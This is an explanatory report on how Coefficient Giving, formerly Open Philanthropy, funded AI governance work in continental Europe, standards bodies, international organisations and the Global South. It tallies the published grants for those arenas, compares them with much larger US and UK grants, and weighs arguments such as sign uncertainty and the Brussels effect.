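# AI governance outside the United States that the largest safety funder left thinly funded

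## The funder, the arenas and what "thinly funded" means

AI governance is the set of norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments write the laws and companies write their internal rules, but think tanks, universities and campaign groups do much of the supporting research, drafting and training, and many of those groups depend on charitable grants. The largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI is Coefficient Giving, an American organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its AI governance money has gone to institutions in the United States, with a smaller share to the United Kingdom. Officials, diplomats and engineers also make AI rules in Brussels, Geneva, Paris, Nairobi and Brasília. People can dispute how little of the money reached work in such places, whether that was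 a mistake, and who else paid, partly because they use "thinly funded" to mean different things.

### Coefficient Giving

The organisation began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 (Arrillaga-Andreessen, 2015) and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its latest change of name, to Coefficient Giving, accompanies a plan to serve many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). For most of its history, it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The story behind our new name*).

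Good Ventures still supplies most of the money. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put total giving so far at $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, with about $2 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion in giving in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the renaming that other donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mainly to global health, so the AI grants probably depend on one couple's fortune even more than the totals suggest.

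Donor and adviser also have close formal ties. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Tuna's interview in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The people who investigate and recommend grants work for a company, Coefficient Giving LLC. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair of the company's four-person board and Moskovitz as a member.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a grant usually starts when one of those investigators finds a person or organisation worth funding, holds a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months (four to six for complex or multi-year grants) examining the plan, the likely obstacles and what the grantee would do with different sums. A longer write-up then goes to the investigator's manager and senior leadership, who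 generally decide within a week or two whether to approve the grant conditionally. If they approve it, Coefficient Giving formally recommends the grant to a body that can pay, such as its own public charity, Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That body runs legal checks and makes the final decision. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid, so in practice staff and leadership decide which grants are made.

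Coefficient Giving's staff find most grantees themselves and only occasionally hold open calls, so a policy group in Jakarta, for example, depends heavily on someone there having heard of it. Paperwork is a lesser obstacle. In 2024, the median wait from approval to payment, excluding universities, was 40 days for non-profits outside the United States and 22 days for those inside it. An 18-day difference is unlikely to keep funding out of a whole continent.

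Staff time is a tighter limit, by the organisation's own account. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026, a staff member expected the AI teams to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures that year, though Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. The staff member wrote that with one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. The post also lists reasons why organisations that perform well still go short: they want other donors, whose money is scarcer; the extra work falls below the funder's bar; their needs have grown since the last grant; or they are waiting in a queue. A gap in the grant record is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered a place and rejected it. One reader disputed the argument about staff time, pointing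 out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder that relies mainly on the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, hires temporary grantmakers who move millions of dollars after a month or two of looking.

These choices would matter less in a field with many large donors. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving concedes that it and Good Ventures make up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and that other funders could correct their blind spots. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, with data up to 2024, lists about $336 million for AI safety from Open Philanthropy since 2017 and about $53 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. In 2023 alone the gap was much narrower, roughly $46 million to $30 million. The figures exclude work on fairness, privacy and disinformation, so they show concentration among donors who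 worry about advanced AI but provide little information about other funders of AI policy.

The concentration of funding has a further effect in policy work, where many grantees want no more than a minority of their budget to come from any one source. According to Coefficient Giving, a dollar from another donor can therefore allow a grantee to accept about a dollar from Good Ventures. If such a group has no other donor, it presumably cannot take much from Good Ventures.

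The number of donors may soon grow. The co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at its IPO price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees, though, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring. But more donors need not mean more independent judgements. Smith described Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main organisations likely to handle the new AI money.

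### The arenas

An arena is a place where people make or enforce AI rules.

In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt them. Their main AI law so far is the AI Act of 2024, which also binds foreign companies that sell in the EU. The Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules.

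Experts on standards committees turn broad legal duties, such as the AI Act's requirements to manage risk and keep records, into technical instructions for companies. Some of these become harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to show that their method meets the legal requirement. International committees also write AI standards, but those don't have the same legal effect in Europe.

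The United Nations can rarely compel anyone on AI, but its members decide which problems count as shared. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, agrees on principles and definitions that its members promise to follow. Legislators elsewhere borrow them. The EU, for example, drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system.

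The Global South here means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Governments there decide whether to pass their own AI laws, which systems to buy for schools, clinics and police forces, and what their diplomats will support at the UN.

### What donors are trying to do

Safety funders aim mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and might pay for research on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Rights-based funders aim mainly to protect people from present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power, and might pay for a court case over facial recognition. Both may fund the same organisation, such as a Brussels group that tracks the rules on general-purpose models. In that case, a count that includes only safety funders will understate the group's budget.

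Coefficient Giving is a safety funder whose aim is narrower than the phrase "AI governance" suggests. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, the organisation defined the field broadly, to include local and global norms, laws and institutions, but said it focused on work likely to improve the outcome of transformative AI, meaning software whose effect on the world is at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Grantees did not have to share that focus, so long as the funder thought their work would help.

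The same essay explains that the funder might pass over an important arena because of "sign uncertainty". This is doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, rather than about whether anyone can achieve it. A $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit has an expected value of 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 a unit. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of doing nothing, a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 20% chance of producing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units and the cost doubles to $50,000 a unit, even though benefit is still twice as likely as harm. Open Philanthropy gave the example of tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk, or might raise it by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards.

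General support is money that a recipient may spend on any part of its work, whereas a project grant pays for a particular piece of it. General support makes it harder for outsiders to work out how much money went to AI governance. For its 2020 list of 37 grants with some AI governance motive, Open Philanthropy could only guess how much of each had served AI governance: over 90% for 22 of them, under 35% for 11, and something in between for four. Splitting a grant by place is no easier. If a think tank with offices in Washington and Brussels receives general support, outsiders can't tell from the grant record alone how much reached Brussels.

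### Three meanings of "thinly funded"

In the plainest sense, an arena is thinly funded if all donors together spend little on it compared with similar arenas. Measuring this means adding up money from safety funders, rights-based funders and any public sources, and checking what the money was for as well as where the recipient has its office. For example, Coefficient Giving says that some former students of BlueDot Impact, a grantee that teaches courses on AI safety, now work at the United Nations. A search for grants to UN bodies would miss that connection.

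"Thinly funded" can also mean a small share of one funder's budget, which is usually what critics of Coefficient Giving have in mind. The share depends on which budget is used. A $1 million grant for work at the UN is about 0.1% of everything Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, and a larger share of its AI spending. The share rises again if AI spending excludes technical safety research, which was never meant for any government or committee and received $157 million in 2025 by Coefficient Giving's count. The result also depends on which programmes count as AI governance. In June 2026 the funder opened a $10–30 million call for research and policy work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing in low- and middle-income countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The Global South looks considerably better funded if that call counts as AI governance than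 if only grants about catastrophic risk do.

Finally, "thinly funded" can mean that there is too little money for the work at hand. This sense matters most for deciding whether anyone made a mistake, but it is the hardest to measure because someone has to estimate what the work would cost. Comparisons between whole fields don't settle the question, because they would make Washington count as thinly funded too. For example, Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropy spent about 20 times as much on climate risk in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024. For a single arena, it is more useful to know how many experts a committee needs and for how many meetings, or how many people in a ministry can read a technical evaluation.

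An invented example shows how an arena can be thinly funded in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a large funder has $200 million a year for AI. It gives $900,000 to a standards committee that has no other donors and needs $1 million to do all its useful work. The committee gets few dollars and less than half a percent of the funder's budget, yet it has 90% of what it needs. The same funder gives $1 million to policy work in a capital city, where other donors give $19 million, but the work worth doing would cost $60 million. The capital gets over 20 times as much money as the committee, yet two-thirds of the work there is unfunded.

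### Three views of the pattern

Defenders of the funder's concentration on the United States argue that a dollar spent in Washington may do more to reduce catastrophic risk than a dollar spent anywhere else, because most of the leading AI companies are American and the US government has the most direct power over them. If they are right, the funder could have chosen well even if an arena was thinly funded in every sense. Their argument is weaker if rules made outside the United States change what those companies do.

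Others think the neglected arenas deserved more, and some of the evidence comes from the funder itself. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, by the head of its AI governance and policy team, lists policy work "in many important but currently neglected countries" among massive gaps, which it attributes mainly to a shortage of promising applications. If that is right, the failure was in not finding or creating organisations to fund, rather than in being unwilling to spend. It also raises the question of how hard anyone looked, since Coefficient Giving normally finds its own grantees.

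The work may also have needed money from a different funder. Coefficient Giving argues that a group working on European policy benefits from having identifiably European funders, because a policy group's funding sources affect its influence. Money from an American billionaire's foundation might do a Brussels advocate more harm than good. That would excuse the funder for holding back, but the advocate would still need a European donor to step in.

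## How much Coefficient Giving spent outside the United States and the United Kingdom

Coefficient Giving has published about $6.1 million of grants for AI governance work aimed at continental Europe, standards bodies, international organisations and the Global South. It made nearly all of these grants between 2021 and 2025, under its old name. A looser count, which adds recipients in Canada, Australia and Israel and several groups whose work is only partly about AI policy abroad, comes to about $13.9 million. A single 2019 grant to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, was $55 million.

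Both totals depend on decisions about what to count, and some of those decisions could reasonably go the other way.

### The 2020 list

The grants made before 2021 are the easiest to sort by country because Open Philanthropy listed them in its 2020 essay on AI governance. Of the 37 grants listed, 26 went to American recipients and nine to British ones, either Oxford University or 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. One paid for scholarships, and one went to the World Economic Forum, which has its headquarters near Geneva.

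The American share is even higher among the 22 grants from the programme's first five years that the funder thought were over 90% about AI governance. Eighteen went to American recipients and only two to British ones, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The other seven British grants were mainly for different work, and the funder guessed that less than 35% of each had served AI governance.

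The one exception, a grant to the World Economic Forum, was very small. The 2020 list gives no amounts, but Longterm Wiki's *World Economic Forum — Global AI Council Workshop*, an unofficial copy of the funder's announcement, lists it as up to $50,000. The grant paid for a workshop on AI policies that could lead to economic prosperity. The Forum's Global AI Council hosted the workshop and developed it with a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

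### Grants since 2020

The tally below includes each grant that Coefficient Giving announced for AI policy, AI standards or training for policy careers, provided the work concerned an arena outside the United States and the United Kingdom. A grant does not qualify just because the recipient is based abroad. For example, the tally leaves out the $130,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended to ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, because it was for technical research on a benchmark of whether AI agents can design and carry out adversarial attacks.

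| Arena | Recipient | Amount | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | Talos Network | $662,378 | July 2024 |
| Continental Europe | Talos Network | $1,493,840 | After July 2024 |
| Continental Europe | Training for Good (two grants) | $461,069 | January 2025 |
| Continental Europe | Langsikt | $660,000 | 2021–25 |
| International organisations | World Economic Forum | Up to $50,000 | 2020 |
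| International organisations | Simon Institute | $1,461,194 | 2021–25 |
| International organisations | Longview Philanthropy, for work with the OECD | $770,076 | 2021–25 |
| Standards bodies | AI Standards Lab | $200,000 | 2021–25 |
| EU and Latin America | Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | $110,000 | 2021–25 |
| No single place | Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, for a website | $212,510 | 2021–25 |
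| **Total** | | **$6,081,067** | |

A range of years means the grant is not on the 2020 list and the funder announced it before changing its name in November 2025. Good Ventures keeps its own database of the grants it pays for, so adding it to Coefficient Giving's database would count many grants twice.

Continental Europe received about $3.3 million, more than half of the total. Around 80% of that went to two organisations that prepare people for policy careers, the Talos Network and Training for Good. Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support* describes the Talos Network as a talent development organisation for careers in European AI policy. Training for Good ran the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, a seven-month programme for people who want to work on emerging technologies. According to Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, the two grants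 to Training for Good covered two cohorts of fellows and some running costs.

The remaining European money went to Norway, which is not in the EU. Open Philanthropy gave Langsikt, a Norwegian think tank, $660,000 over three years for advocacy on AI safety policy there. Only one grant in the tally had policy work in the EU itself, rather than training, as a stated purpose. Open Philanthropy recommended that grant of $110,000 to the Observatorio, a Spanish-speaking research group on catastrophic risks, for "AI policy research and science diplomacy efforts in the EU and Latin America". The public record therefore shows that the funder paid to train future Brussels officials and advisers but spent very little on advocacy about the AI Act while legislators were writing it.

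International organisations come next, with about $2.3 million. The largest of these grants gave $1,461,194 in general support over two years to the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank that promotes international cooperation on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also recommended €720,000, worth about $770,000 at the time, to Longview Philanthropy, a British adviser to donors, for a joint project with the OECD on policies to reduce existential risks from AI. The OECD's part in this project is less visible in the record because Longview was the recipient. None of the grants in the tally went directly to the OECD or to a UN body.

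Work on standards received far less. Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000, about 3% of the total, to the AI Standards Lab for developing standards and risk management frameworks.

Spending on the Global South is harder to measure but was probably lower still. Only the Observatorio's $110,000 grant mentions Latin America, and part of that was for the EU. The Observatorio's other grant paid for AI Risk Explorer, a website that collects information on AI risks and could serve readers anywhere. No grant in the tally mentions Africa or Asia.

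### Borderline cases

Several other grants could belong in the tally, depending on how one draws the boundary. Adding them in steps has this effect:

| What the count includes | Adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The grants in the tally above | | $6.08 million |
| Recipients in Canada, Australia and Israel | $3.58 million | $9.66 million |
| Carnegie's international research and the Safe AI Forum | $1.61 million | $11.27 million |
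| Global Shield, in full | $2.32 million | $13.59 million |
| Small training grants in Hungary, Argentina and the Spanish-speaking world | $0.29 million | $13.88 million |

Including the $2.7 million grant to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem would increase the strict total by 44%, more than any other single change. Israel is a rich country in neither the EU nor the Global South, so the grant adds nothing to funding for the places critics usually have in mind. The same is true of the $580,236 for Good Ancestors, an Australian advocacy group, which appears in Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. That money was for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, which also include pandemics, so some of it may have had little to do with AI.

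The Canadian case is stronger. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative*, another copy of the funder's text, records $300,000 in July 2024 for a project encouraging countries to cooperate on global risks from AI. The recipient is Canadian, but its subject is close to that of the Simon Institute. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a Washington think tank, but Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* records $443,732 over two years for research on international AI governance. A reader who cares more about the work's subject than its location would include both, bringing the strict total to about $6.8 million.

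The Safe AI Forum is best known for organising dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it, totalling $1,167,513, for "its work on AI policy". That description names no country, so it is unclear how much of the money was for diplomacy.

Counting all of Global Shield's broadly described grant, as the looser total does, almost certainly overstates what went abroad for AI. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.32 million over two years for Global Shield's advocacy on global catastrophic risks, and said the group would focus first on the United States and Australia. The money came from both the AI and the biosecurity programmes. If it were split evenly between the two countries and the two subjects, only about $580,000 would be for AI policy in Australia.

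The smallest cases hardly change the overall total, though they matter for the Global South. Open Philanthropy recommended $189,000 to Carreras con Impacto for mentoring and Spanish-language courses on catastrophic risks, and its mid-2025 list includes $77,000 for research scholarships at AI Safety Argentina. Neither grant was specifically for governance. If both grants and all of the Observatorio's $110,000 count as Latin American, the region's total rises to $376,000. AI Safety Hungary received $22,450 for seminars and career advice.

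The funder's 2026 call for work on AI and wellbeing in low- and middle-income countries could more than double the strict total. The funder expects to award $10–30 million, and even the low end of that range exceeds the total. According to Arizona State University, the call covers policy development as well as research, but excludes projects that only build AI tools for particular health problems. Applications were open until 21 August 2026, and the amount is what the funder plans to award, so it can't yet be checked against a list of awards. Research about poorer countries can also take place in richer ones, so the awards will need to be sorted by where recipients are based as well as by subject.

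### Comparison with American and British grants

The CSET grant was nine times the total of the strict tally. But it was unusually large for its time, so grants of a more typical size are a fairer comparison.

Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11.5 million over two years for the institute, an American think tank. One year of that support nearly equals the total for all grants outside the United States and the United Kingdom. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, received $3 million over two years from Open Philanthropy, close to the total for all of continental Europe.

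British recipients also received much more than those elsewhere in Europe. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation that grew out of the Oxford institute on the 2020 list, received two grants in February 2025 totalling about $3.4 million, according to Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records another $2.8 million in June. These three grants, made within five months, total slightly more than the strict tally.

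Open Philanthropy's other recent support for GovAI includes grants of $2.5 million, $600,000 and $400,000. It also recommended about $5.4 million over four years for a technical AI governance programme at Oxford University. The two British institutions therefore received at least $15.2 million between them. That is two and a half times the strict tally of grants outside the United States and the United Kingdom, and more than even the loosest count.

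The grants cover different lengths of time, which affects these comparisons. Oxford's grant averaged about $1.4 million a year, the Simon Institute's about $730,000 and Langsikt's $220,000. Oxford received nearly four times as much as the Simon Institute in total, but roughly twice as much per year. The gap between Washington and the rest hardly narrows, because the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received almost $5.8 million a year.

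A recipient's location also doesn't always match the place it tries to influence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy works on standards and international governance, among other AI policy subjects. If it spent 10% of its grant on those two subjects (an invented figure), that would be about $1.15 million, or almost six times the AI Standards Lab's grant. GovAI's research also extends beyond British policy. Some of the money given to American and British organisations therefore reached the neglected arenas, so the strict tally probably understates funding for work on them. It is a better measure of funding for organisations based in or dedicated to those places, which is what matters for building local expertise.

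### What the public record leaves out

Coefficient Giving does not publish all of its grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from August 2026, counted 226 public grants in 2025 in the two funds it treated as AI safety, but its compiler did not know the non-public total. Some non-public grants could easily be for policy groups abroad, which may have political reasons to avoid attention. Any such grants would raise the tally by an amount that nobody outside the organisation knows.

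The record also excludes money that other donors gave on Coefficient Giving's advice. In its *Request for Proposals*, an open call for AI governance projects, Coefficient Giving told applicants that a strong proposal might receive money from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists. A staff member wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that by May 2026 the organisation was advising dozens of other AI safety funders. If a European group found a European donor this way, the grant would be partly due to Coefficient Giving but would not appear in its database. Coefficient Giving believes that European policy groups benefit from European money, so this omission may be larger for Brussels than for Washington.

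The tally may also miss recent grants. The open call listed international AI governance among its six subjects and accepted applications from any country, although groups that US law did not recognise as charities faced extra checks. When Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026, it said it had already funded some applications but did not say which. Some of those grants may have gone to the arenas in the tally, so the $6.1 million is best read as a total up to about mid-2025.

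Any missing funding would have to add about $9 million to the strict tally just to match the funding for the two British institutions, and about $49 million to match the single grant to CSET.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has since grown so quickly that the older grants look small almost everywhere. The available totals cover different things, and none of them separates AI governance from the rest:

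| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team | $46 million | $157 million | |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion (projection) |
| Public AI safety grants (outside estimate) | | About $400 million | About $1 billion (expected) |

The first row comes from Coefficient Giving's annual letter of March 2026, and the second from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026. Field-building means training people and starting organisations to help an area of work grow. The third row is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimate, which adds up the public grants from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The second fund may also pay for work on other risks, which could explain why the estimate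 for 2025 is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure.

The 2026 totals are forecasts, but the September figures make the $1 billion forecast believable. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger's warning in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year now looks too cautious.

The strict tally, which covers more than five years, equals about 1.7% of the funder's commitments in 2025 alone. It would be about 0.6% of one year's commitments at $1 billion a year. These percentages overstate the neglect because the yearly totals include technical research. A governance total would be a much better denominator, but the funder has not published one. Subtracting the technical team's $157 million from the $351 million committed in 2025 leaves $194 million, and the tally is about 3% of that. This is a rough estimate, because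 the description of the $351 million does not mention governance.

Much of the new money went to a few large grants. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI systems with human intentions. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. The Resolution grant is 26 times the strict tally, in which the largest grant, to the Talos Network, was under $1.5 million. None of the three large grants is for policy work in a particular country, so they do not show that the funder preferred US policy work to EU policy work. They do show how much it can now give to an organisation it strongly believes in.

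Coefficient Giving's preference for larger grants could make small groups abroad harder to fund. Its open call said that it typically preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year, and that projects needing less than $200,000 a year should ideally find other funders. The Observatorio's website, at about $106,000 a year, is well below that amount, and Langsikt is just above it. The preference applied regardless of country, and smaller projects could still apply if other funders had rejected them. But organisations in places with few AI policy groups are more likely to be new and small, and so more likely to need less than $200,000 a year.

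Evidence about where Coefficient Giving's policy spending will go next is limited, and most of it concerns the United States. In the closing notice for the open call, Coefficient Giving said it expected its giving to AI governance to keep growing in 2026, with its staff spending more time finding and filling gaps themselves. By the summer, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it was hiring for US AI policy roles in Washington. In September, it announced that it had recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work there. The announcement mentioned no equivalent appointment for Europe, the UN or the Global South.

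## The arguments over where the money should go

The most direct public explanation of Coefficient Giving's focus on the United States is a footnote in Luke Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's AI governance team, was explaining why his list covered only one country. He called the US "plausibly the most important jurisdiction" because the leading companies are there, and added that many other countries sometimes follow it. He also said he knew much less about politics and policymaking elsewhere. The post gave his personal opinions, and he disclosed that he sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, without pay or shares.

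Unfamiliarity with other countries is a good reason for one person to stick to American policy, but a weaker one for a large funder, which can hire people who know Brussels or Brasília. The stronger case for the funder's choices rests on Muehlhauser's claims about American companies and American influence, though much of that case is inferred from facts about the industry rather than stated by Coefficient Giving.

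### The case for concentrating on the United States

American companies have most of the money for AI. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion in private American investment in 2025. China's reported total was $12.4 billion, though that leaves out much of the money its government directs. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy proposals from the Brussels think tank CFG. A funder worried about the most capable models therefore has good reason to start with the United States, where companies build most of them.

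These figures are hard to dispute, but a company must also obey the law wherever it sells. The figures also give a funder a reason to work on China. Chinese developers produced 35 notable AI models in 2025 and American developers produced 59, according to a count by South Korea's science ministry that Brookings cites. Coefficient Giving seems to agree that China matters. Its 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, included a post for a Mandarin speaker who would support Chinese work on AI safety and cooperation with the West, but no equivalent post for Europe, the UN or the Global South.

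The next premise is that the American government has the most power over these companies. In June 2026 it used export-control rules to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings recounts that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A European regulator or a UN body probably couldn't have the same effect worldwide.

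That order controlled who could use the models, which is different from requiring a company to make them safer. A donor who wants safety rules needs a government that is both able and willing to write them. Washington's willingness changes with elections, so money spent there could have an enormous effect or almost none.

Defenders can also argue that American rules spread to other countries. Muehlhauser thought global regulation was necessary, but he had not seen a proposal for a new multilateral agreement or institution that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He guessed that the best route was for the US to adopt an effective policy and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it had with its October 2022 controls on chip exports. If he was right, funding work on US policy would also support global rules at an earlier stage.

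His route depends on Washington acting first. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought American AI rules were unlikely to spread abroad as European ones might, because the US was unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU. A company that already meets a strict European rule has nothing to change when a laxer American one takes effect. This argument for paying attention to Brussels came partly from within the funder's own circle, since Anderljung was head of policy at GovAI, one of Coefficient Giving's main British grantees.

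A shortage of time may also be a reason to favour Washington. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, a list of arguments for and against from early 2022, includes the objection that EU legislation will matter little if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) arrives within about five years, because the law would not have had time to change how companies work. Coefficient Giving wrote in a 2026 job advertisement that the time left before transformative AI appeared to be shrinking, which makes the objection more pressing. But the EU has passed the AI Act since the list was written, so a new grant for Brussels would pay for work on how officials interpret and enforce it, which can take months rather than years.

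Limited staff time gives the funder a more practical reason to prefer large American grants. Coefficient Giving described people, rather than funding, as its biggest constraint, and said that its grantmakers each accounted for more than $10 million a year on average. It expects more from its new US policy team, with each grantmaker accounting for tens of millions of dollars a year, according to *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, its advertisement for jobs in Washington. Someone who could investigate ten grants a year would move $2 million if each grant were $200,000, and $20 million if each were $2 million.

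This is a reason to make large grants, but they needn't be American. It also weakens the idea that money spent in Brussels comes at the expense of work in Washington. If money sits unspent because nobody has time to investigate grants, a European grant displaces others mainly by taking up a few weeks of someone's time. Hiring someone who knew European politics would make more time available.

According to the advertisement, Muehlhauser's team directed more than $140 million in 2025. That figure is a better measure of governance spending than the roughly $194 million left after subtracting technical research from the funder's AI total. The published grants for the neglected arenas total $6.1 million over more than five years, or about 4% of the team's giving in 2025 alone.

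### Whether regulation would help at all

The reason for caution that the funder has explained in most detail is sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Adding a 20% chance of equal harm doubled the cost per expected unit from $25,000 to $50,000.

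The same arithmetic works for other chances of harm. The expected benefit is 100 times the difference between the chance of benefit and the chance of harm, and the cost per unit is $1 million divided by that result:

| Chance of benefit | Chance of harm | Expected benefit | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 30 units | $33,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
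| 40% | 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 units | No expected benefit at any price |

As the chance of harm rises, a grant's value falls slowly at first and then very fast. A 20% chance of harm lowers the value as much as cutting the chance of success from 40% to 20%. This is why a funder that accepts many failures, as Open Philanthropy said it did, can still be wary of policy work. A failed research project usually wastes the money, whereas a successful campaign for the wrong law can make things worse.

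Whether doubt about a grant's effects rules it out depends on how much benefit the funder demands for its money. In 2020, Open Philanthropy hadn't settled on a threshold for this kind of grant. If it had wanted a unit of benefit for every $40,000, it could have accepted a 10% chance of harm but not a 20% one. It said the doubt was often large enough to make it set a goal aside, and that this happened more often in AI governance than in some other areas, such as grants to machine learning researchers for technical safety work. It therefore favoured research into which policies would help, along with training and advice for governments.

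None of this explains why the money went to Washington instead of Brussels. Open Philanthropy's example of an uncertain goal was tighter regulation "in the U.S. and Europe". If the doubt applied equally to both, it was a reason to spend less on campaigns for regulation and more on research and training everywhere. To explain the preference for Washington, someone has to show that European regulation was more likely to do harm than American regulation.

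One argument against funding EU work is that American AI companies earn more in Europe than Chinese ones do, so strict EU rules might slow the Americans down and let a Chinese developer reach AGI first. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, a list from early 2022, includes this argument and notes that it is strongest if AGI is easy to make safe, because then the main question is who controls it. But an American law would have the same drawback, probably to a greater degree, because it would bind American companies in their home market and leave most Chinese developers unaffected.

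Another risk on the list is that a public debate on AI safety could make it a partisan issue or prompt politicians to join a race to build AGI, both of which could also happen in Washington.

A better explanation may be that grantmakers knew less about Europe. Someone who can't tell a clumsy proposal from a good one should assume a higher chance of harm. If a local expert could spot the bad proposals and reduce that chance from 20% to 10%, the cost of each unit in the table would fall from $50,000 to about $33,000. Muehlhauser's footnote partly supports this explanation, though he was writing about his own knowledge and did not connect it to sign uncertainty. If this explanation is correct, the funder could have solved much of the problem by hiring.

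By April 2023 Muehlhauser had become less doubtful. He tentatively supported twelve policies for the United States, including licences for developing the most advanced models, independent safety tests, reports of serious incidents and emergency switches for large computing clusters. He wrote that many of them would plausibly be good in other jurisdictions. EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, so critics could reasonably say that the funder had some policies worth supporting in Brussels while the law could still be changed. Defenders could reply that he thought none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, and that a few months is a short time to find and fund advocates.

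### How EU law reaches American companies

The legal argument for funding work in Brussels is that EU rules have a wide reach. An EU regulation applies directly to companies and individuals, without each member state having to pass its own version. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a comparison of international AI rules, explains that the AI Act also covers companies outside the EU if their systems produce results that affect EU citizens. The Act therefore applies to OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, as long as it serves Europe.

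The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders the "Brussels effect", and Siegmann and Anderljung applied her work to AI. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change the products they sell elsewhere, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law. The GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, had produced both.

A company that has built a compliant product for Europe can sell it everywhere, or it can keep a second version for other markets. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, it is more likely to sell one version if:

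- the European market is too large to abandon, and multinational companies serve it;
- the EU's rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise there is nothing to spread;
- the EU has enough expertise to write workable rules and enforce them;
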